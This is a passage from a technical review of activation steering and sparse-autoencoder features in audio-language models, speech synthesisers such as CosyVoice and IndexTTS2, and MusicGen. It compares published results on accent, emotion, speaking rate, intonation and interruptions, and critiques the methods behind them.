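Part of those gains only brought the models up to chance. Nine of the tasks appear to have four options and one has two, so guessing would average 27.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 7.6% to 29.0%. Kimi-Audio rose from 21.2% to 30.9%, but its accuracy on emotion fell from 83.5% to 18.0%. Some of the improvement may come from the models following the words less, without judging the voice any better.

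Steering at text positions can be enough if the relevant information has already reached the language model. Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, ran each question with the recording and again with silence. At the last position of the prompt, they computed the difference between the two runs' activations in selected layers and added it to the final-layer activation. They selected layers containing attention heads whose attention to the audio predicted correct answers on separate questions. This raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds from 49.2% to 57.3%. Selecting layers through random heads raised it by only 2.2 points. Because the difference is added after the last layer, it can only strengthen an effect that the recording already had on the answer.

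### Steering a named feature

The SAE features in *AR&D* come from Qwen2-Audio's language model, and an automatic pipeline named them from captions. To steer the model, the researchers picked features whose names relate to a target emotion or gender. They set such a feature to a fixed value, applied the TopK rule again, and replaced the layer 26 activation with the decoded result. Because TopK keeps 250 features, activating an inactive one removes the weakest of the others. The paper doesn't separate audio positions from text positions.

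The test used 1,004 emotional clips from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, and 4,874 clips of men and women speaking. Llama 3 70B judged the answers. These are the shares that moved to the target:

| Change | Raw activation entries | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Sad to happy | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Happy to angry | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Female to male | 0.09 | 0.61 |

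The effects are large and show that the named features influence the answers, but not that the influence is specific. A model that answered "happy" to every question would score 1.0 on the first two rows. The researchers did not measure whether the steered model could still transcribe the words or answer unrelated questions. They also did not run the model with the SAE inserted and the features unchanged, so reconstruction error may have contributed to the figures.

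Raw entries are also a weak baseline. Their automatically generated names fitted them poorly, so the entries chosen for "happy" may have had little to do with happiness. A difference-of-means vector from happy and neutral clips would be a much stronger baseline, but the paper doesn't include one.

It is unclear whether the 0.61 describes steering toward female or toward male, because the text lists "female" as a target while the table reports a change from female to male. The researchers attribute the low score for anger to a shortage of angry samples. That shortage could explain a poor anger feature, but not a low score on the test, because the clips being steered were happy ones.

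### Moving accented speech towards a standard accent

Accent suits a labelled contrast because people with different accents can read the same sentence. In *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied eight accents in Qwen2-Audio's encoder. For each accent, they drew 1,000 pairs of recordings and subtracted the average activation for accented speech from the average for standard English. They scaled the resulting vector to length 1 and added it to every frame at one layer. They tested all 32 encoder layers this way, at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5.

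The evaluation used different speakers and sentences. For each accent, Sun and colleagues took 100 utterances that the model had transcribed perfectly and 100 that contained errors. The word error rates on these 200 utterances were:

| Accent | No change | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| South African | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% |
| Canadian | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
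| Northern Irish | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| Irish | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning trained a small number of added parameters. It did better on the three non-native accents, which had about 800 training pairs each, and worse on the others, which had between 44 and 197.

Steering worked best at layers 15 to 19 (counting from 0). Steering at layer 31, the last layer, sharply increased errors for every accent. Sun and colleagues also measured how far a vector at each layer moved accented speech towards standard speech at the encoder's output. That measure was highest from layer 21 onwards, so it was a poor guide to the best layer for transcription.

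The size of the improvement is probably misleading. Half of each test set consists of known errors, so the starting error rates are far above what a user would normally see. The sweep has 128 combinations of layer and strength, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing among them.

The Canadian result is especially odd. If half the utterances have no errors and the overall rate is 37%, the other half must average about 75%. A Canadian accent is unlikely to cause errors in three-quarters of the words in a read sentence. Many of these outputs may not have been proper transcripts, in which case the vector may have got the model to transcribe again rather than corrected for an accent. Steering with a random vector, or with the vector for a different accent, would help distinguish these explanations.

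### Inducing a task

A vector can also replace an instruction. In *Steering Speech-Language Models*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same recordings with different instructions, such as to transcribe or to summarise. To compute the vector, they took the mean activation at the last prompt token for the target task and subtracted the mean for the other tasks. Because the recordings are the same for every task, differences between speakers and words should cancel. They then added the vector at a single layer. This method is known as contrastive activation addition. For transcription, 300 utterances were enough to compute the vector.

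The table gives word error rates for LibriSpeech and character error rates for CommonVoice, a collection of volunteer recordings in many languages. The test used five of those languages. All results are for Qwen2-Audio.

| Prompt | Steering | LibriSpeech | CommonVoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 239.9% | 159.7% |
| None | Random vector, all positions | 196.7% | 178.1% |
| None | Task vector, text positions only | 14.9% | 48.8% |
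| None | Task vector, all positions | 8.4% | 39.5% |
| Yes | None | 4.2% | 28.6% |
| Yes | Task vector, all positions | 3.8% | 25.7% |

The random vector is a good control, since it has the same length as the task vector and fails completely. The task vector clearly contains information about transcription, although an ordinary prompt works better than the vector alone. Combining the two works better still and makes the result depend less on the prompt's wording.

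Steering the audio positions nearly halved the error rate on LibriSpeech compared with steering text positions only, although Baroudi and colleagues had worried that it would blur the recording. But the text-only version steers far fewer positions, which weakens the comparison. Without an instruction, the text positions are just the chat's formatting tokens and the words generated so far, while a ten-second recording fills about 250 audio positions. The text-only version also seems to have used the same layer and strength, so a stronger vector might have closed part of the gap.

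Steering without a prompt failed in two typical ways. The model often transcribed the recording correctly and then kept generating text, and it tended to write Russian and Arabic in Latin letters. Adding a prompt reduced the first problem. To address the second, Baroudi and colleagues computed another vector from written translation tasks. This vector lowered the Russian error rate of a second model, Phi-4-Multimodal, from 91.4% to 62.2%, but did not help that model with Arabic.

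Vectors from text can also affect how a model reasons about speech. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on 100 written maths problems with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, then subtracted the second set from the first. The resulting vectors raised accuracy on spoken questions by an average of 2.5 percentage points across four models, compared with 1.4 points for vectors from spoken versions of the problems. The gains were uneven, and on college mathematics the text-derived vectors lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 27.4% to 20.0%.

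### Directing attention to part of a recording

Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, used contrasting instructions to find out when a sound occurs. To locate a cat, for example, they subtracted the activation for an instruction to analyse everything from the activation for a question about which part contains the cat. They added the difference to the residual stream and measured how much attention the text positions paid to each part of the recording. For a window starting at position $i$, they computed

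$$R(i) = \frac{P_{\text{steered}}(i)}{P_{\text{unsteered}}(i)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the window's share of all text-to-audio attention. The window with the highest ratio, averaged over the later half of the layers, was the predicted location.

The test set had 500 recordings, each made of three clips of about five seconds with a second of noise between them. The clips contained animal sounds or speech in different languages. The predicted window covered this much of the correct clip on average:

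| Method | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random window | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Asking the model for the start time | 31.8% | 46.8% |
| Steering and measuring attention | 60.9% | 68.7% |

Scores vary widely by position, which the averages don't show. In Lin and Lee's table, Qwen2-Audio did worst on the first clip (36.9%) and best on the middle one (73.4%), although they write that the middle clip was the hardest for both models. It was the hardest for Audio Flamingo 3, which scored 48.3% there. That is only slightly above the 41.6% for a random window, which overlaps the middle more often than the ends.

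The experiment shows that the models have usable information about timing that their written answers don't reflect. Whether the steering is necessary is less clear, because the experiment compares attention under steering with a written answer, and part of the advantage may come from reading attention directly. Measuring attention after asking about the cat without steering would have been a closer control. Lin and Lee also don't test whether redirecting attention improves the model's answers.

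### Interrupting a model while it speaks

Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. Each time step combines the user's incoming sound with the model's own speech and text, so there are no separate audio and text positions to choose between, and the more important choice is when to steer.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user interrupts the model. It used the logit lens to measure whether intermediate layers predicted the user's next sound or the model's own output. In the model PersonaPlex, the layers normally switched to predicting the user almost immediately. After an interruption, the switch took seven or eight time steps (about 0.6 seconds).

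The steering vector is the average activation when the layers mainly predict the user, minus the average when they mainly predict the model's own output. The labels come from thresholds on these predictions, so nobody has to annotate the conversations. When a detector registers the start of an interruption, the vector is added at full strength for one time step, then at two-thirds and one-third strength for the next two.

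To test the effect, Chang and colleagues wrote 100 questions whose first word is essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" They measured how often the answer was correct and how often it named the first word:

| Model | Measure | No interruption | Interruption | Interruption with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | Correct | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| PersonaPlex | First word named | 74% | 40% | 72% |
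| Moshi | Correct | 43% | 22% | 34% |
| Moshi | First word named | 67% | 29% | 64% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | Correct | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | First word named | 29% | 16% | 24% |

Naming the first word is the more informative measure because half the statements are true, so a model that agreed with everything could get about 50% correct, as much as PersonaPlex does without an interruption. The recovery in PersonaPlex and Moshi is large compared with the standard error of about 5 points. However, Chang and colleagues tuned PersonaPlex's layer, strength and duration on the same questions, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

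Unlike *AR&D*, this study checks for side effects. On a separate test of interruptions, scored from 1 to 5, none of the three models' scores changed by more than 0.09. Steering at the wrong moment did reduce answer quality, and more frequent false alarms reduced it more.

### Discovered features and labelled contrasts

A labelled contrast needs no SAE, adds no reconstruction error, and can work with a few hundred examples. It can also target things that are not properties of a sound, such as the task or whether the model is attending to the user. *AR&D* would have difficulty naming a feature for "transcribe this", because its names come from captions of the recordings and the instruction is not in the recording.

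Discovered features are useful mainly because they can reveal a concept nobody thought to label. If the features in a dictionary are named, a researcher can also try steering a concept without first collecting examples of it. *AR&D* uses feature names to steer happiness, anger and gender, but these are among the most commonly labelled properties of speech, so the results don't show that the features can reveal unlabelled concepts.

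None of these studies compares an SAE feature with a difference-of-means vector on the same task in an audio-language model. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) makes that comparison for text models. The closest experiment in an audio-language model is by Huang and colleagues. On Audio Flamingo 3, their selected neurons reached 38.8%, while a conventional steering vector in the same part of the encoder reached 20.9%. This suggests that changing a few selected units can work better than adding one dense vector. But these are ordinary neurons, chosen anew for each recording and never named, so the result is only weak evidence about SAE features.

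The missing test would be easiest to run on emotion. *AR&D* and Baroudi and colleagues both steer Qwen2-Audio on IEMOCAP, but they measure opposite effects. *AR&D* counts how often steering moves an answer away from the original emotion. Baroudi and colleagues use a vector for the task of recognising emotion, which raises accuracy from 70.0% with a prompt alone to 74.2%. Researchers could compare an SAE feature directly with a happy-minus-neutral vector by applying each to the same clips, adjusting their strengths until they change equally many answers, and then measuring how much each damages transcription.

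## Steering speech synthesis

Researchers can test steering more directly in a speech synthesiser than in an audio-language model. If steering with a laughter feature works, the output contains laughter, which people can hear and a classifier can score. Researchers also know which words the voice should say, so they can use a speech recogniser to check whether the output still contains them.

### Where steering enters the chain

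CosyVoice 3's language model chooses the speech tokens that its flow-matching model turns into a spectrogram. The language model receives the text and a short sample of the voice to imitate, with the sample encoded as speech tokens. Each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so steering the language model early in a sentence can affect everything after that point. Steering the flow-matching model changes how the tokens sound without changing which tokens are used.

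The language model seems to be a better place to steer emotion than the flow-matching model. *CoCoEmo* (2026) found that emotional prosody (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech) comes mainly from the language model. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (Wang, Bailey and Dang, 2026) found that the language model keeps emotion largely separate from the speaker's identity, while the flow-matching model mixes the two and generalises poorly to new speakers. Steering both models made the emotion more intense but lowered speech quality and gave less control over the proportions of a mixed emotion.

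Some speech synthesisers pass the language model's activations, as well as its tokens, to the next stage. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026) studied two of them, CSM and Fish Audio S2. In both, the language model chooses only the first token of each frame, and a smaller model uses that token and the language model's final activation to fill in the rest (31 tokens in CSM and 9 in S2). Vigneaux and Cole generated each sentence with a full stop and with a question mark, then swapped parts of the two versions over the last word. Giving the smaller model the other version's activations moved the pitch melody 98% of the way to the other version in CSM and 91% in S2. Swapping the first tokens instead moved it only 1% and 11%. Intonation in these systems is therefore best steered through the activations.

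### Laughter, gender and speed in CosyVoice 3

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* is the most direct test of named SAE features in a synthesiser. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of CosyVoice 3, using about 250 million tokens. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which an average of 50 are active per token. Gemini 3.0 Pro named the features from text, one-second audio clips, or both. Its names were less reliable for audio features than for text features.

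The steering experiments use layer 20 of 24. At each speech token, the researchers apply the additive rule from the Whisper hallucination study, which shifts feature $j$ by $\alpha\, s_j\, \bar z_j$, where $s_j$ sets the sign and $\bar z_j$ the scale. The text positions stay unchanged. With 40 voices and 10 texts, each setting produces 400 recordings. These are the averages:

| Feature's automatic name | Measure | No steering | Steered |
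|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like vocal events | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 at $\alpha = +60$ |
| Speaker-gender cues | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 at $\alpha = -50$; 0.063 at $\alpha = +50$ |
| Speech-rate variation | Voiced duration | 3.96 s | 10.57 s at $\alpha = -50$; 2.75 s at $\alpha = +50$ |

The effects are large, and two of the features work in both directions. Inserting the SAE could alter the voice by itself, because it leaves 18% of the variance at this layer unexplained, but this could not make speech both slower and faster. The gender feature also shifted both male and female voices.

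Classifiers produced the laughter and gender scores, and no listeners rated the recordings. A classifier can give a high laughter score to a recording in which the voice laughs but never says the sentence, or to distorted sound that no person would call laughter. The study includes no comparison with CosyVoice 3's own laughter marker or with a difference-of-means vector, though both would have been natural choices.

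The way features were selected also limits what the results show about whether a feature's name predicts its effect. To find candidates, Koriagin and colleagues trained probes on labelled speech, steered individual features in a few samples, and scored the sound with external classifiers, so the features in the final experiment had probably already shown an effect. Another layer 20 feature, number 233, is named "The sound of human laughter", but the paper gives no steering result for it. Steering every feature with a laughter-related name would show how often such a name predicts laughter in the output.

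The paper is also unclear about which positions the researchers changed. The main text says that the tokens of the voice sample stay unchanged, but the appendix says that steering applies to them too. This matters most for gender, because if steering alters the sample, the model may be imitating what now looks like a different speaker.

### Whether 60 is an extreme setting

The value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing $\bar z_j$, which the paper describes only as an activation scale. An $\alpha$ of 60 looks extreme compared with the strengths of 3 and 5 in the Whisper hallucination study, which shares an author and used the feature's average value as the scale.

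But an average can include or exclude the tokens in which the feature is inactive. A typical feature in this SAE is active in 50 of every 16,384 tokens, or about 0.3%. If $\bar z_j$ averages only over those tokens, $\alpha = 60$ adds sixty times the feature's usual value. If it averages over all tokens, the same setting adds

$$60 \times \frac{50}{16{,}384} \approx 0.18$$

times the usual value, which is a mild change. The second definition would also give rare features a smaller push than common ones at the same $\alpha$. Reporting how high the feature goes during real laughter would settle the question.

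Koriagin and colleagues also write that the speed feature preserves the spoken words, but they report no word error rate for speed, laughter or gender. Voiced duration can't show whether the words were preserved, because it rises both when the voice draws out each vowel and when it repeats a phrase or continues with nonsense after the end of the sentence.

### Emotion features against a plain vector

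*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* makes the comparison that the CosyVoice 3 study lacks. It steers IndexTTS2, a synthesiser that takes the speaker's voice from one recording and the emotional style from another. The SAE was trained on activations from layer 16 of the language model, using 56,000 generated utterances, one for each combination of 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions (including neutral).

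To find features for an emotion $e$, the researchers compared emotional and neutral versions of the same sentence in the same voice. A feature counts as active in an utterance if it is above zero for at least one token. Its score is

$$\Delta_i^{(e)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D}\left(\mathbf{1}_i^{(e)}(u) - \mathbf{1}_i^{(\text{neutral})}(u)\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_i(u)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active in that version of utterance $u$. The six best anger features all scored 1, so each was active in every angry version and in no neutral one. Such perfect separation is impressive, but if only a few style recordings represented anger, the features could be responding partly to those recordings.

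Steering adds the directions of the six best features to every generated token. The researchers compared this with a difference-of-means vector and with six random SAE features. Emotion similarity is the cosine similarity between the output and average real speech with the target emotion, as represented by the model emotion2vec. Twenty listeners also rated emotion and naturalness from 0 to 5:

| Added to neutral speech | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners: emotion | Listeners: naturalness |
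|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Difference of means | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The selected SAE features and the plain vector perform almost equally well. Their similarity scores differ by at most 0.006, and their listener ratings differ by about 0.1, reported without confidence intervals. The SAE features give slightly better speaker similarity for anger and happiness, and worse for sadness.

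The automatic score is also a poor measure of the emotion people hear. Random features scored within 0.02 of the selected ones on anger, but listeners heard far less emotion in speech steered with random features across the test. Features chosen by the size of their activation reached an anger similarity of only 0.822, well below random features, which would be strange if the score measured anger reliably. Scores for removing an emotion have the same problem. On sadness, random features reached 0.939 and the selected ones 0.941.

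At high strength, the SAE features had a clearer advantage. Their word error rate was 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the plain vector. In the worst case, steering with the plain vector caused about 15% of the words to be left out. However, the comparison doesn't match the two methods by how much emotion they added, and it depends on the lengths of the vectors. Six perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, so the same multiplier can have a stronger or weaker effect than it does with a difference of means. A fairer comparison would plot word errors against listeners' emotion ratings for both methods.

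The SAE adds some insight into how the model produces emotion. Raising a single emotion-related feature increased the average pitch from 168 to 191 hertz and made the voice louder, without significantly changing duration. Other tests suggested that one feature was enough to steer happiness, while anger and sadness benefited from several. The top six features for the three emotions did not overlap. A single difference-of-means vector doesn't provide this breakdown. The breakdown depends partly on the size of the dictionary, though, because an SAE with 10,240 features instead of 4,096 spread the emotions over more directions.

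### Emotion in the flow-matching model

In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered emotion at a later stage of synthesis, without an SAE. They worked with CosyVoice 2, F5-TTS and E2-TTS. The last two use flow matching to generate the whole spectrogram and have no separate language model to steer.

To build their vector, they synthesised speech from neutral and emotional voice samples, stretched the activations to a common length, and took the difference between the neutral and emotional averages at each time position. They then tried the vector from each position on new speech and scored the results with emotion2vec. The final vector is a weighted combination of the 200 vectors that worked best. During synthesis, they add it to the activations at every position in several layers and rescale each activation to its original magnitude.

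Steering at a strength of 2 raised F5-TTS's emotion similarity from 0.055 to 0.275. The word error rate rose from 2.14% to 2.79%, and similarity to the original speaker fell only from 0.66 to 0.64. Xie and colleagues had also used emotion2vec, the model that measured emotion similarity, to help choose the vector, so they repeated the measurement with a second model, SenseVoice, and got a similar gain. Listeners gave a score of 4.00 out of 5 for how well the strength of the emotion matched the intended level, or 3.46 when the voices came from datasets that weren't used to make the vector.

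The usable range of steering strengths is narrow. Xie and colleagues found that a strength of 3 could make speech unintelligible. Their comparison with other emotional synthesisers is rough, because the competitors' scores come from published demo recordings, which developers usually select for quality.

These results are compatible with the finding that emotion comes mainly from the language model. A flow-matching model can still change the emotional sound of the tokens it receives, and in F5-TTS and E2-TTS it has to produce the emotion itself. Steering only the early refinement steps of F5-TTS had little effect, while steering the middle and late steps had more.

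### Setting the speaking rate

Speaking rate is easier to isolate than emotion, because software can change a recording's tempo without changing its pitch. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, took 500 recordings and made a slow and a fast version of each. They ran all three versions through the synthesiser's language model and averaged the activations at one layer. With $\mu$ for these averages, the rate direction and the position of an activation $h$ along it are

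$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_{\text{fast}} - \mu_{\text{slow}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{fast}} - \mu_{\text{slow}} \rVert}, \qquad s(h) = (h - \mu_{\text{normal}})^{\top}\hat v$$

They compared ordinary steering with a rule they call clamping, which sets the position along the direction to a fixed value:

$$\text{adding: } h' = h + k\Delta\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{clamping: } h' = h + \bigl(k\Delta - s(h)\bigr)\hat v$$

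The unit $\Delta$ is half the distance between the slow and fast averages, and $k$ is the requested strength. Suppose $k = -2$ and the activation is already at $-1.5\Delta$ because the voice has been speaking slowly. Adding moves it to $-3.5\Delta$, while clamping moves it to $-2\Delta$. In a model that continues from its own output, these extra pushes can accumulate. At $k = -2$, the three synthesisers gave these results:

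| Model | Rule | Words per second | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | None | 3.54 | 6.6% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Adding | 0.56 | 86.1% | 0.10 | 92% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Clamping | 2.14 | 8.6% | 0.52 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | None | 3.48 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0% |
| MOSS-TTS | Adding | 0.67 | 40.6% | 0.53 | 25% |
| MOSS-TTS | Clamping | 2.05 | 9.1% | 0.79 | 0% |
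| CosyVoice 2 | None | 3.44 | 7.3% | 0.81 | 0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | Adding | 2.13 | 55.3% | 0.73 | 0% |
| CosyVoice 2 | Clamping | 2.46 | 16.2% | 0.81 | 0% |

The table overstates clamping's advantage, because adding has a stronger effect at the same $k$. To slow speech to about three-quarters of its normal rate, adding needed a $k$ of 0.66 in MOSS-TTS and 1.22 in CosyVoice 2, while clamping needed 1.47 and 1.73. Both rules generally worked well at such moderate targets, but in Qwen3-TTS, adding never slowed speech below 85% of its normal rate.

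Clamping caused more word errors than adding when used to speed up CosyVoice 2's speech. On a public benchmark of 1,088 sentences, clamping raised the word error rate from 2.4% to 17.6%, while adding raised it only to 4.2%. Clamping increased the speed by 29% and adding by 21%.

These measurements cast doubt on the claim that CosyVoice 3's speed feature preserves the words. Voiced duration grew by a factor of 2.7 in the CosyVoice 3 experiment. CosyVoice 2, which has a language model of the same size, garbled more than half the words when steering by addition slowed its speech by a factor of only 1.6. The SAE feature might be a cleaner direction, but showing that would require measuring the word error rate. Koriagin and colleagues could also have clamped the feature to a fixed value, as *AR&D* did in an audio-language model.

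In all three synthesisers, a probe could distinguish slow from fast speech almost perfectly at nearly every layer, but steering worked only around the middle, so the probe did not help in choosing the layer. For CosyVoice 2, Verdini and colleagues chose layer 14 of 24 and found weaker effects toward the output. The speed feature in CosyVoice 3 is at layer 20, so a similar feature nearer the middle, if one exists, might need less steering.

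Verdini and colleagues also asked people to compare steered speech with unsteered speech that software had stretched or compressed to the same tempo. The 36 listeners made 800 comparisons of Qwen3-TTS speech. They preferred the steered version in 48.2% of them and the processed version in 40.8%, and heard no difference in the rest. The advantage is small, but the comparison is useful because users would otherwise adjust the tempo with such software.

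Fixed steering strengths also cause problems over long texts. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a language model, Llama 3.2, continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* while steering the model moves its prose between calm and storm. Unsteered synthesisers read the result aloud, so the project is not evidence about steering a voice.

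Its method could still be useful for speech. At each step, the system generates passages at eight settings, and a probe selects the one closest to the intended intensity. The selected passages followed the plan much more closely than passages from a single setting (a rank correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.80). The 0.96 is partly circular because the same probe selects and scores the text, but the artist's ratings also followed the plan closely (0.88). However, a language model judged 58% of the passages degenerate (incoherent, off the story or in a chatbot's voice), compared with 50% without steering. A synthesiser could similarly generate a sentence at several strengths, discard the versions with wrong words and keep the one closest to the target.

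### Changing the melody of one word

Emotion and speaking rate apply to a whole utterance, but "It's Marilyn." and "It's Marilyn?" differ in the melody of the last word. Prompts give little control over that melody. Vigneaux and Cole tried 18 style tags in Fish Audio S2, such as "questioning", but none produced a rising melody, and only a question mark worked reliably.

The main steering vectors came from recordings of people saying the same sentences while imitating falling and rising melodies. The transcripts had no punctuation, so the vectors could not simply represent a question mark. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for the two melodies, and it was added from the start of the last word onward. After steering, between 56% and 72% of recordings crossed the boundary that best separated statements from questions. Vectors computed without recordings of the speaker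 being steered did about as well.

An output could cross that boundary without having the intended melody. In a typical English question, the pitch starts low on the last accented word and rises, but only 11% of the steered statements in CSM and 1% in S2 followed that pattern. Most jumped to a high pitch and stayed there. Steering towards a fall produced the typical falling melody in at most 2% of cases and made the voice rougher, especially at higher strengths. Vigneaux and Cole based these findings on pitch and other acoustic measurements, using three sentences and without testing listeners.

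In an earlier version of the experiment, which used vectors from punctuated text, they also tested a classifier's weights as a steering direction. The classifier separated statements from questions well, but its direction moved the melody only 5% of the way in CSM and 14% in S2, while the difference of means moved it about 75% in both. The Whisper hallucination experiments lacked a control vector made from the weights of a classifier on raw activations. Given this result, such a vector might steer badly because classifier weights make poor steering directions, so it would be less informative if the SAE outperformed it than if the SAE outperformed a well-tuned difference of means.

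## Music models and audio codecs

An SAE may need more active features to describe a frame of music than a frame of synthesised speech, because a speech synthesiser usually produces one voice at a time, while drums, bass, guitar and a singer can all sound within the same 20-millisecond frame of a pop song. Music also has structure that lasts much longer than the single frames an SAE processes. A chord progression takes several seconds and a verse perhaps half a minute. Codecs pose a separate problem because they are trained to copy the waveform accurately, and nothing in that training favours vectors in which "violin" has its own direction.

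### Finding features in MusicGen

MusicGen, Meta's music generator, is a transformer that predicts codec tokens step by step, each step covering about 20 milliseconds of music. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) ran about 160,000 clips, most ten seconds long, through a small and a large version of the model without text prompts. They then trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at five layers of each version, using expansion factors of 4 and 32, with either 32 or 100 active features.

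Together these SAEs have about 1.1 million features. Singh and colleagues dropped every feature that was active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation clips, which left 4,697. Half of those came from one SAE with 65,536 features, 100 of them active at a time, at layer 2 of the large model. Only 170 came from the small model.

The filter influences these counts a great deal. A feature counts as active in a clip if it is above zero in even one of roughly 500 steps. In that largest SAE, an average feature is active in 0.15% of steps. If those steps fell at random, the feature would appear in

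$$1 - (1 - 0.0015)^{500} \approx 53\%$$

of clips and fail the filter. The rule therefore favours features whose activity is concentrated in a few clips. That suits genres and rare instruments, but it would discard an excellent detector for singing if more than a quarter of the clips contained a singer.

To name a feature, Singh and colleagues took the ten clips with the highest mean activation. They gave the joined clips to Gemini Flash 1.5, which proposed names, and used classifiers from Essentia, a music-analysis library, to tag genre, mood and instruments. They then used CLAP to score how well each candidate matched the clips. Flash 1.5 scored higher than three newer Gemini models, but this may reflect CLAP's scoring more than the quality of the models. Eighty people then chose the best of several candidate names for three clips per feature and rated their confidence, which averaged 3.96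 out of 5 for Essentia's tags and 3.19 for Gemini's names. A broad tag such as "rock" is easier to accept than a specific description, and the study had no control in which people saw names from an unrelated feature.

Names fitted the features better in the later layers of the large model, again according to CLAP. Singh and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict a feature's layer from its activation profile. It was right 50% of the time for the large model and 41% for the small one, and they conclude that layers have more distinct roles in the larger model. But 62% of the large model's filtered features and 40% of the small model's come from layer 2. Unless they balanced the layers, always guessing layer 2 would have been right about as often for the small model and more often for the large one.

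### Familiar concepts and sounds without a name

Some features match established categories, including four that Singh and colleagues labelled by hand as taiko drums, hardstyle techno, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others respond to sounds that clearly belong together but have no standard term in music theory. One responds to electronic beeps and glitches, another to single sustained notes on any instrument, and a third to bell-like sounds that waver. A fourth responds to programmed piano like that in pop ballads, apparently because of its rigid timing and compressed dynamics.

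These are the best examples so far of what unsupervised discovery could offer in audio, since nobody would have thought to collect labelled clips of "romantic poppy MIDI piano". They are still guesses based on a few clips, and Singh and colleagues propose treating such features as hypotheses. One easy test of the piano feature would be to play the model the same ballad with rigid and with human timing.

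All eight examples concern timbre, texture or style. None is a chord progression, although Singh and colleagues use chord progressions to introduce the problem. Their method makes such a feature hard to find because it averages each feature over a ten-second clip, which discards the order of events and favours whatever stays the same throughout. A clip of that length is also too short to contain both a verse and a chorus. *From Isolated Feature to Orbits* (2026) makes the related objection that SAE studies of music models look at features one at a time and overlook the relations between musical concepts.

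Some evidence suggests that the features are more than accidents of one training run. Three SAEs with different settings each learned a feature for distorted rock at layer 36 of the large model. A feature for droning folk winds at layer 12 also shared five of its top ten clips with a feature for Eastern European wind music at layer 36. Such an overlap is very unlikely by chance in a large collection, but Singh and colleagues picked these cases from the extreme end of the distribution. Most pairs of features shared no clips, and the researchers did not compare SAEs trained from different random starts.

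### Steering MusicGen

Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen by adding a feature's direction at every step, scaled to the highest activation the feature reached in its top clips. They compared steering at this strength with no steering, using the prompt "Simple melody". They counted a feature as improved if steering made the output more similar to the feature's top ten clips, as measured by CLAP. Across all six SAEs, 268 of 1,071 features (25%) improved, with rates for individual SAEs ranging from 15 to 35%.

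Full-strength steering brought the output closer to the feature's own examples only 25% of the time. This is a weak result, because a vector unrelated to the feature might do so about half the time by chance, or less often if it damaged the sound. The strength may be part of the reason, since the rule holds the feature near its maximum for the whole piece and the experiment included no weaker setting.

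A listening test gave better results. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which version matched an example of the target: the unsteered clip, the clip steered with the feature, or the clip steered with a random direction of the same length. They chose the feature 66 times out of 100 and the other two 17 times each. The test used only the 50 features that had steered best according to CLAP, so it shows that some features have an audible and fitting effect, but not how common such features are. The random directions were also at a disadvantage, because nobody had picked the best 50 from a thousand of them.

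Methods that use labeled data have also steered MusicGen. In *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025) used the weights of a linear probe as the steering direction for a genre. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) varies the steering strength over time and can introduce several concepts at different times. Varying the steering over time suits music better than keeping it constant, however the direction was found.

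### An SAE and a labelled contrast at equal damage

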